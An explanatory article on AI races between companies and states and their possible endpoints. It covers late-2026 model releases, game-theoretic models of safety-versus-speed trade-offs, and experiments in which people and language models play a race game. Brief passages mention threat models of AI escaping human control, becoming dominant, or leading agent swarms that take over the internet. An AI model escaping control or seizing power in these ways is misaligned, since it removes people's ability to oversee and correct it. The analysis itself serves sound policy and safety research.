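# Foreseeing the long-run consequences of AI races and deployment strategies

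## What has to be foreseen, and by whom

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) compete to build more capable systems, and each decides how to release its own. The competition and the release decisions both have consequences that may outlast the companies, such as who holds power afterwards and whether people still control the machines. Nobody has yet seen such a race end, but the people in it still have to make decisions, and they usually justify them partly by what they believe will happen.

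### Race, deployment strategy, endpoint

A *race* is a contest in which developers or states gain by reaching a capability first and may give up safety for speed. This potential loss of safety separates a race from ordinary commercial rivalry, which can be fierce without endangering anyone. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, described them as the company's answer to GPT-6 Astra, which its rival OpenAI had released two months earlier. Anthropic charged a fifth less for ordinary use and was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. These facts alone show only commercial rivalry. But Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the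 bottom" and so make the risks of AI more acute.

A *deployment strategy* is a developer's policy on when, to whom and in what form it makes an AI system available. On 23 October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled its model Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to release the model's weights, the numbers set in training, under an open licence on 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Anyone can download, run and alter an *open-weight model*. Moonshot could have changed its mind in the twelve days before the release but not afterwards, because a company cannot recall a file that strangers have copied.

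An *endpoint* is the lasting situation in which a race or a deployment leaves the world. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss two endpoints of a race between the United States and China to *superintelligence*, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A state with a decisive lead might replace the present system of rival powers with one it dominates, or the AI might escape human control and become dominant itself. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which they quote, assumes that some human government will end up dominant. They also mention analysts who expect espionage to erase any lead, in which case the rivalry would continue without a winner.

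### The race in late 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models on public sale, and their order depends on the measure used. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 3 December. A week earlier, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had come first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), which compared models on tasks from fields such as chip design and finance. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave both models and four others real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. China is far behind in computing power and AI revenue. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of the world's AI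 computing power since 2022 at 72 per cent and the Chinese share at about 10 per cent. It estimates that China's six leading AI firms have about a tenth of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. China is much closer in the quality of its models. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days before, while the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using a different index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, so the closed companies' true lead may be longer.

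Whether China is running the same race is disputed. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match capable humans at most cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues are also doubtful. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do. This evidence is limited to public conduct, so it would not reveal a secret programme. It is also limited to governments, and Moonshot is competing at the frontier whatever officials in Beijing may want.

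### Who decides, and what hangs on it

Company leaders decide whether to enter the race and how fast to move. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for entering on the grounds that the danger of AI depends on the choices of those who build it, and that a careful company at the front can pull the others towards better practice. Amodei admits that such a company also accelerates the whole field. He rejects a halt for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe the third. The strategy therefore depends on a judgement about systems that do not exist yet, and a reader who accepted the first two reasons but not the third could conclude that the company should close.

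Decisions about release also require foresight, though they look more short-term. Anthropic shipped Fable 5.2 with safeguards that, Forlini reports, block high-risk cyber activities such as writing code to exploit software flaws. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten such safeguards later, but how much they achieve depends on what other developers release. If open-weight models stay about three months behind, by early 2027 people will be able to run a system of similar general ability on their own hardware without Anthropic's safeguards. Deciding to publish weights, as Moonshot did, requires looking even further ahead, because the developer has to consider every use that anyone will ever find for the model.

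In the autumn of 2026, Amodei and others proposed *pacing*, the deliberate slowing or staging of AI development. A company that slows down alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document Anthropic had to file before selling shares, concludes that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will do the rest only if the whole industry does. Each company's decision therefore depends on what it expects the others to do.

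Governments face the same choices, with the added risk of war. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the best-known argument for such a programme, which is that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China would not start a preventive war as it watched the lead grow and that Washington would use its lead for safety, an aim in which they find the Trump administration has shown little interest. The two sides mostly agree that a lead is useful but disagree about what a government would do with it, and measuring chips or models cannot settle that.

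Legislators choose rules that will still be in force after the technology has changed. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 lawmakers answered Amodei's call for a slower pace by demanding liability laws and a ban on superintelligence. These demands suit different outcomes. Liability works when people can still sue and courts can still award damages after the harm, while a ban makes most sense to someone who thinks the harm would be irreversible.

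Investors decide how much money the race gets. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in its rival SpaceX's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the filing's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thought the same filing played down the danger by mentioning extinction only briefly and evasively. The readings are compatible, since a risk factor names a danger and need not give its probability. Investors who want to know how likely the catastrophe is have to look elsewhere. Meanwhile, Anthropic had made a large bet on one view of the future, committing roughly $800 billion to computing, by Mowshowitz's count in late October.

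### Forecast, scenario, storyline, plan

Writing about the future of AI comes in several kinds, and readers often take one for another.

A *forecast* is a statement of how likely an outcome is that can later be scored against what happened. An example is "There is a 30 per cent chance that an open-weight model will lead the Progress Index before 2028." A single result proves little about the forecaster, but over many forecasts one can check whether outcomes given a 30 per cent chance happened about 30 per cent of the time.

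A *scenario* is a coherent description of one possible future, with or without a probability. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five and gives no probability for any of them. In the one called "Take-Off", AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030, the economy grows substantially, many people lose their work, and developers neglect safety because they are racing. The Office deliberately leaves out anything that the British government might do, so that officials can test their policies against each scenario. Someone who reads "Take-Off" as a forecast will therefore wrongly expect the government to do nothing. The description also stops in 2030, while developers are still racing, so it does not show the long-run outcome.

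A *storyline* is a single scenario written out step by step with dates and quantities. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, published in 2025. The detail makes a storyline easy to check but unlikely to come true as a whole. If a storyline has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening given that the earlier ones did, the full sequence has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰). Its author may still think it more probable than any other storyline of the same length.

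A *plan* describes what somebody intends to do. One can ask whether it would work and whether its author will stick to it, but asking how probable it is, as one might ask about rain, makes little sense.

Anthropic's filing shows how these can be confused. The company says its models may develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, but gives no probability for this scenario. By Mowshowitz's reading, it also plans to use AI to improve AI, and justifies the plan with a conditional forecast that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. A hurried reader could conclude that Anthropic predicts its models will outpace its safeguards, or even intends them to. Public warnings have a similar problem. In September, Ortutay reports, Amodei said that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. The deadline makes this sound like a forecast,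 but "could" doesn't specify a probability, so if September 2027 passes without such a takeover, people could still disagree about whether he was wrong.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

An insurer does not know which drivers will crash next year, but it knows fairly well how many will, so it can set a price. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight reserved the word *risk* for cases like this, where one can calculate the odds, and called the rest *uncertainty*. Under *deep uncertainty*, people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* adds disagreement about how to value the outcomes.

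The AI race involves disputed models, uncertain probabilities and conflicting values. Analysts don't agree on what a lead is worth. Some think superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and so disarm a nuclear power, while others, as Rendall and colleagues report, think countermeasures would prevent this. Rendall and colleagues also cite the researcher Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large threat to human survival or that it poses none. They quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. Other people would find that trade insane, and more data would not settle the disagreement.

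Unlike an insurer's forecasts of car crashes, predictions of an AI race can also affect whether it happens. Rendall and colleagues argue that China, even if it is not racing now, may feel compelled to start once enough Americans describe it as a competitor in a race.

The Government Office for Science holds that more data cannot resolve uncertainty of this kind. That seems slightly too strong, since researchers can now measure the lag of open-weight models, which was once a matter of opinion. But data cannot settle the large questions before the decisions fall due. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, goes further, arguing that under such conditions predictions often undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions. Climate researchers have long argued over the opposite worry, that when experts decline to give probabilities, everyone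 else makes up their own with less information.

### Methods and their inputs

People use several methods to foresee the long-run consequences of an AI race, and these methods differ most in what they require at the start.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Game models | Players, their payoffs, and how much safety each can trade for speed | The choices that self-interested players would make |
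| Laboratory races and wargames | People or AI models, with roles and rules | A record of what the players did |
| Reasoning from stable end states | Candidate endpoints and the conditions that would hold each in place | Endpoints that could last, and routes to them |
| Historical comparison | Records of earlier technology races | What leaders expected, set against what happened |
| Expert forecasting | Questions with a deadline, and people's judgements | Probabilities |
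| Dated storylines | Measured trends and assumptions about how they continue | One future in detail |
| Sets of scenarios | The few factors that are both important and uncertain | Several contrasting futures |

Judging a particular release requires narrower information: what the model can do, who would get it, and what those people could already do without it. Methods for choosing under deep uncertainty start with the possible policies and compare them across a large number of possible futures to find one that does tolerably well in most of those futures.

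## Game models of where a race ends

A game model assigns each player a payoff for every combination of the players' choices. The modeller then looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. For an AI race, the equilibrium shows whether the players keep racing and how likely they are to end in disaster. This method needs no record of earlier races, but its results depend on the payoffs the modeller chooses. Modellers who chose slightly different payoffs have reached opposite conclusions about whether racers will ever stop.

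### Safety as the price of speed

Most later models start from the one in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published in *AI & Society* in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended. The other teams' precautions don't change these odds, because those teams never finish.

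A team receives 1 for a safe win and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. A team with zero enmity does not mind who wins safely, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities, and the leader is 0.3 ahead. Full safety would set the leader back by 1, more than three times its lead. If it chose a safety of 0.5, the laggard could overtake it with a safety just under 0.2. The laggard would take that gamble, because it would have almost a 20 per cent chance of a safe win and would otherwise get nothing. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety to 0.3. The laggard would then have to drop every precaution to draw level, and a win without precautions is a certain disaster. So the leader wins with a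 safety of 0.3, and the probability of disaster is 0.7.

Lower enmity reduces the risk of disaster because a laggard that still gets something from a rival's safe win has more to lose by taking risks. If the leader has a lead of Δ and a safety level of s, the laggard must drop its own safety below s − Δ to overtake, while staying behind gives it a payoff of (1 − e)s, where e is enmity. It stays behind as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, so the leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken. With the same lead of 0.3, halving enmity to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety to 0.6 and cuts the probability of disaster to 0.4.

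Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could also agree to take more precautions than they would in equilibrium. At an enmity of 0.5, an agreement on full safety would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.6 to 1 and the laggard's from 0.3 to 0.5. At full enmity, it would give the laggard nothing, so in this model teams need some goodwill before they can agree even to a treaty that makes everyone safer.

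### What the teams know, and how many there are

In the worked case, both teams knew both capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. The model has n teams, each with a capability drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. The probabilities below are for full enmity and a μ of 2.

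| What each team knows | Equilibrium safety (at most 1) | Disaster, two teams | Disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) for every team | 0 | 0.60 |
| Its own capability x | x/(en − e + 1) | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e for the leader | 0.42 | 0.67 |

The formula for ignorant teams comes from comparing the benefit and the risk of a small cut in safety. A cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s times e. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en).

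Knowing rivals' capabilities can increase the danger because teams can see when skimping on safety would help them win. A team that knows only its own capability skimps on safety if it is weak, so a reckless team wins only when all the teams are weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader skimps whenever the runner-up is close, and this happens more often with capable teams. The paper's abstract states without qualification that information increases the risk, but its formulas allow exceptions. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, the probability of disaster is 0.78 when teams know only their own capability and 0.67 when they also know each other's.

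More teams usually mean more danger, as the table shows. The exception is again a race in which each team knows only its own capability. There, if capability matters enough, extra teams can reduce the danger because the best of them is less likely to be weak. The effect is small. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, which is a weak reason to break up a laboratory.

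Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms bring more danger, using a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a firm would suffer the catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources make disaster less likely when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms spend some of them on safety, and more likely when there are more. A government that restricts computing power to reduce the risk could therefore increase it if only a few firms are racing.

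All of this assumes that having the highest score, or making the most effort, greatly improves the chance of winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the original model. If two states have net scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)), where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. When m is zero, the race is a coin toss, and as m grows, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues. When m is 6, a state with a net lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time.

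Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners helps little when the outcome is mostly luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, openness is safer until the decisiveness parameter, m, reaches about 6. Below that level, states that discover they are far apart compete less, and states that discover they are close gain too little from recklessness. They also consider races in which the loser's tests endanger everyone too, as when both sides run risky experiments along the way. Each state's precautions then reduce only part of the danger but slow it down just as much, so each takes fewer. With full enmity, equal contributions to the danger and no information, states choose half the safety they would if only the winner's tests were dangerous.

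A long lead is also less reassuring when states can wait and learn how to make a technology safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this situation. In the model, a moderately hostile laggard holds back from the risky technology until it has caught up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the paper, report that a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

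### A catastrophe that everyone shares

One would expect a sufficiently terrible outcome to frighten racers into stopping. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it does not, in a model first circulated in December 2025. Two states can deploy an AGI worth V, at a cost of I. It is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, each state suffers ruin at a cost of D. The state that deploys second gets a share S of the prize, which Tan takes to be close to zero. The expected payoffs are:

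- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The ruin term (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it drops out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But the leader can expect to gain from deploying only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", in which states deploy at an expected loss. Suppose that AGI is as likely to be safe as ruinous, the winner takes everything, I is 1 and D is 10. States then rush to deploy an AGI worth more than 2, though they can expect to gain only if it is worth more than 12. If D is 100 instead, the threshold for rushing stays at 2, while the break-even value rises to 102. Tan concludes that a limited disaster serving as a warning would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

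The algebra is correct, but it compares only two situations, and somebody deploys in both. If the AGI in the same example is worth 5, the leader expects −3.5 and the follower −5, so leading is better than following. But if neither deployed, both would get 0. A state that expected its rival to hold back would therefore do best to hold back too, and a larger D would give it more reason to. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given because the race is already under way, and contrasts this with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players choose beforehand whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint is stable once the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage. Tan's pessimistic result therefore depends on assuming that the rival would accelerate even if the other state held back, and only under that assumption does the size of the catastrophe not affect the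 comparison.

The ruin term also returns when a player thinks itself more careful than its rival. Leading is then worth an extra D times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If a company gives itself a 50 per cent chance of deploying safely and its rival 40 per cent, and D is 10, this premium is 1, enough to cover the whole cost of deployment. The company would deploy an AGI with no commercial value just to prevent the rival from going first. Perversely, the more it fears ruin, the more reason it has to hurry. Amodei's case for keeping a careful company at the front has this structure, and Tan finds versions of it in statements by Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, though at most one of them can be right about being the safest.

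Tan offers two remedies. A regulator could make developers post a bond that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate. The liability would have to be 2D, twice the cost of global ruin, to align private decisions with the interests of both players. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much, though a smaller bond would still help. Alternatively, the winner could promise the loser a share of the prize. In the example, that share would have to be 45 per cent, and it approaches half as D grows. But the prize in this model includes dominance over the loser, who would therefore be poorly placed to enforce the promise.

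### Pausing out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by letting restraint reduce the danger. Two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe with probability 0.15, while a winner that paused never does. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe does damage C, which may be much larger than 1. In *Racing to the precipice*, a team with full enmity considered a disaster no worse than losing. In this model a disaster can be far worse than total defeat, so a state that would lose everything to its rival may still prefer losing to risking a catastrophe.

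Write s for the safety of a racing state (0.85), P for a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and σ for technological uncertainty. Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by exp(B), where B is (1 − s)/σ. Comparing the expected payoffs gives two conditions:

- If the rival pauses, pausing is best when C is at least W(1 − exp(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.
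- If the rival races, pausing is best when C is at least sW(exp(B) − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

For evenly matched states, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Risk 15%, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
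| Risk of racing doubled to 30% | C above 0.6 | C above 21.3 |

In the first row, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause, whatever they expect of each other. In between, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, and which one happens depends on trust. This middle range differs from the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by defecting even when the other cooperates.

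If one state is far ahead, it may pause while the other races. With a lead of 0.3 and the assumptions of the first row, the frontrunner pauses whatever the cost of catastrophe, C, while the laggard races unless C exceeds about 3.9. When only the laggard races, it wins about 18 per cent of the time, so the overall risk of catastrophe is under 3 per cent, compared with 15 per cent when both race.

Surprisingly, the more dangerous race in the last row of the table is no easier to leave. This is because Roussel and colleagues use one number for both the risk of racing and the speed gained by it, so doubling the risk also makes a racing rival much harder to beat. They chose 15 per cent after reading surveys in which the median expert put the chance of human extinction at around 5 per cent, but large minorities put the chance of very bad outcomes at 10 per cent or more. The surveys did not cover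 how much speed a state would gain by accepting the risk.

The model's pause also differs from what most people would call a moratorium. When both states pause, they run a slower race with perfect precautions, and one of them still wins safely and collects the prize. A ban that left everyone without superintelligence would have different payoffs, and if nobody can make superintelligence safe, the model's pause is impossible. The paper cites open letters, polls and the safety institutes founded since 2023 as signs that governments may nevertheless be approaching the thresholds. These are good evidence that worry has grown, but none of them measures C for Washington or Beijing.

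### Slowing down while a rival watches

Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh are mainly about whether a firm that holds back can expect its rival to do the same. In the earlier one, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each of two firms advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. Only advances that push the frontier further create danger, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. A firm wants to continue as long as the proportional gain in its profits exceeds the *hazard*, the rate at which disaster occurs.

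If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a ceiling, a point past which even a firm that believed its rival was about to stop would not find it worthwhile to continue. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. The ceiling may still be very high. In one example, both firms stop at the ceiling when the cumulative probability of disaster is about 78 per cent (for a rivalry parameter γ of 1, with β = 0.3, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4). A firm whose rival had never started would have stopped at about 44 per cent.

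When each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm has too little trust that the other is rational, neither stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is again certain. Faster detection usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can do harm, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping first.

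*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) lets firms speed up and slow down as often as they like, which makes it the closest of these models to the pacing that Amodei and others proposed that month. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, and a firm's top speed is set at 1. A disaster can happen only while the best AI is ahead of the safety threshold. A firm's profit is exp(αA − βA′), where A is its own capability and A′ is its rival's, so α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's.

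If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the outcome depends on how it compares with two cutoffs. The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), is the profit growth that firms forgo by pacing together. The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is the profit growth that a firm forgoes by pacing alone while its rival races. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, firms race and cannot sustain pacing. When it is between the two, either universal racing or pacing can be an equilibrium. When it is above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not.

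Suppose racing raises a firm's profits at a rate of 30 per cent a year, a racing rival lowers them at a rate of 20 per cent a year, and safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. The cutoffs are then hazards of 5 and 15 per cent a year. Below 5 per cent the firms race for ever, and at a hazard of 4 per cent they have about a one in seven chance of lasting fifty years. At a hazard of 20 per cent they can stay level with safety research and run no risk. In this model, a mildly dangerous technology can therefore have a worse endpoint than a very dangerous one. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If it moved at 80 per cent of racing speed, they would fall to 2 and 6 per cent.

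Fudenberg and Koh also model the delay between a firm's internal progress and its deployment, during which a rival cannot see what the firm has built. A firm can cheat for that long before its rival finds out and starts racing, and it keeps the lead it has built. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 15 per cent, firms can keep pacing with a delay of up to about a year if the hazard is 6 per cent, or nearly six years if it is 10 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh recommend embedded outside evaluators to shorten the delay. By Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic would admit such evaluators unilaterally. That would let rivals catch Anthropic cheating sooner, but Anthropic would learn no more about them.

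The result holds only if everyone knows where the safety threshold lies and nothing goes wrong below it, which is a demanding condition. But it may also be too pessimistic, because the firms in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about wider losses would find pacing easier.

### Numbers that nobody has

Researchers can measure some of these models' inputs. Raschka's figures, for instance, put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the closed ones. But to use such a lead in the formula Δ/e, one must also know how much extra time full safety would take. If it would take a year of extra work, a 93-day lead under full enmity allows a safety level of about 0.25, and the probability of disaster is about 75 per cent. The probability is about 22 per cent if full safety would take four months, and zero if it would take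 three. Nobody knows which of these times is closest, or whether any amount of extra work would be enough.

Two rival states could each believe they are ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. The models with public information exclude such disagreement by assumption.

Enmity is even harder to measure, because the payoff 1 − e has to cover everything that happens to a player after a rival wins, from lower sales to military subjugation. Tan acknowledges that neither the cost of ruin nor the probability of safety can be observed, and suggests giving the loser a larger share than the formula requires to leave a margin for error. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is difficult to quantify. They would infer it from how confidently scientists speak about the remaining steps,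 which can be observed, though confident scientists may be mistaken. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, has sliders that let readers set their own probability of doom.

The probabilities of disaster that these models produce are therefore illustrations, not forecasts. Some of the policy advice is fragile too, because it can reverse depending on the value of an unknown number. Openness about capabilities helps or harms depending on decisiveness, and restricting computing power helps or harms depending on how many firms are racing.

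Giving the loser a larger stake works better. It reduces the danger in the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Tan and Roussel and their colleagues for all plausible parameter values. An exception is *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where reducing β, the harm from a rival's progress, raises the lower cutoff and makes pacing harder to sustain, because firms that hurt each other less have less reason to avoid racing together. All these results assume that the players calculate well enough to find the equilibrium, which experiments with people and AI models can test.

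## Races played out by people and by AI models

An equilibrium analysis assumes that players calculate correctly and choose only from the moves the modeller gave them. Researchers can relax these assumptions by having people, or now language models, play out the race. A laboratory experiment keeps the moves fixed and measures how far players' choices depart from the equilibrium. In a wargame, players act as governments and companies and can try anything they think of, so they sometimes make moves that no analyst had listed.

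### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more at once, whatever the rival did:

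| Your payoff for the round | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You play Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| You play Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, it had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew which would be the last. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner then risked a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Losers always kept their earnings from the rounds.

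In a nine-round race, two players who always play Safe tie and earn 59 units each. Two who always play Unsafe can expect 61 each if the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 27 if it is 60 per cent and 7 if it is 90 per cent. At the two higher levels, both would therefore do better if they always played Safe. But a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and it raises the player's expected payoff from 59 to 99 even at a maximum risk of 90 per cent.

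Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, would predict their play. The results from the 340 people who finished supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both levels. A third group, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, chose it 64 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence that risk matters. The experimenters added that group later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two. The difference in play is no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality and other personal traits.

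The rival's last move mattered more. In a simple version of the analysis, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. The experimenters looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed. The effect is smaller and just misses statistical significance (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis they had planned beforehand, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

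The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That effect is barely significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out how players opened the race (p = 0.11). After a player's own Unsafe move, a larger lead slightly raised the odds of another Unsafe choice. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that players behave this way because they fear falling behind, but the rules suggest a simpler explanation. Losers never face a setback, so anyone who expects to lose should play Unsafe in every round, because it pays more and carries no risk.

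The same rule limits what we can learn about AI from the experiment. In the game models a disaster strikes everyone, but in the experiment it strikes only the winner and costs a few pounds at most. Players risked only their own money, so the results are weak evidence of how people treat a danger to others. Every player also had a rival, so we can't tell from the data how much more safely people would have played without one.

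### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which appeared a month after that paper, had seven language models play the same game, with the same payoffs, hidden ending and three levels of risk. Each model played against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, Unsafe made up 17 per cent of GPT-5-nano's choices, 22 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's and 33 per cent of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 per cent of the time, close to the human figure of 56 per cent, and the three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

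The table below shows how play changed with the maximum risk. Its first row comes from a model Fernández Domingos and Han built to interpret their results. In that model, players copy whichever strategies earn most.

| Unsafe choices (per cent) | Risk 10% | Risk 60% | Risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory (players copy success) | 99 | 98 | 2 |
| People, from round two | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |
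| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |

In theory, play should switch from almost entirely Unsafe to almost entirely Safe as the risk rises from 60 to 90 per cent, but people's choices showed no such switch. Fernández Domingos and Han brought their model close to the human results only by adding a lot of noise and making success count for much less. Among the language models, Claude Opus 5 came closest to switching, choosing Unsafe nearly every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. It chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time on average, which implies that it also nearly always chose Safe at 60 per cent risk, where theory predicts Unsafe play. Two copies of a model that reliably choose Safe both do well, but games between copies don't show how the model would fare against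 a rival built by another company.

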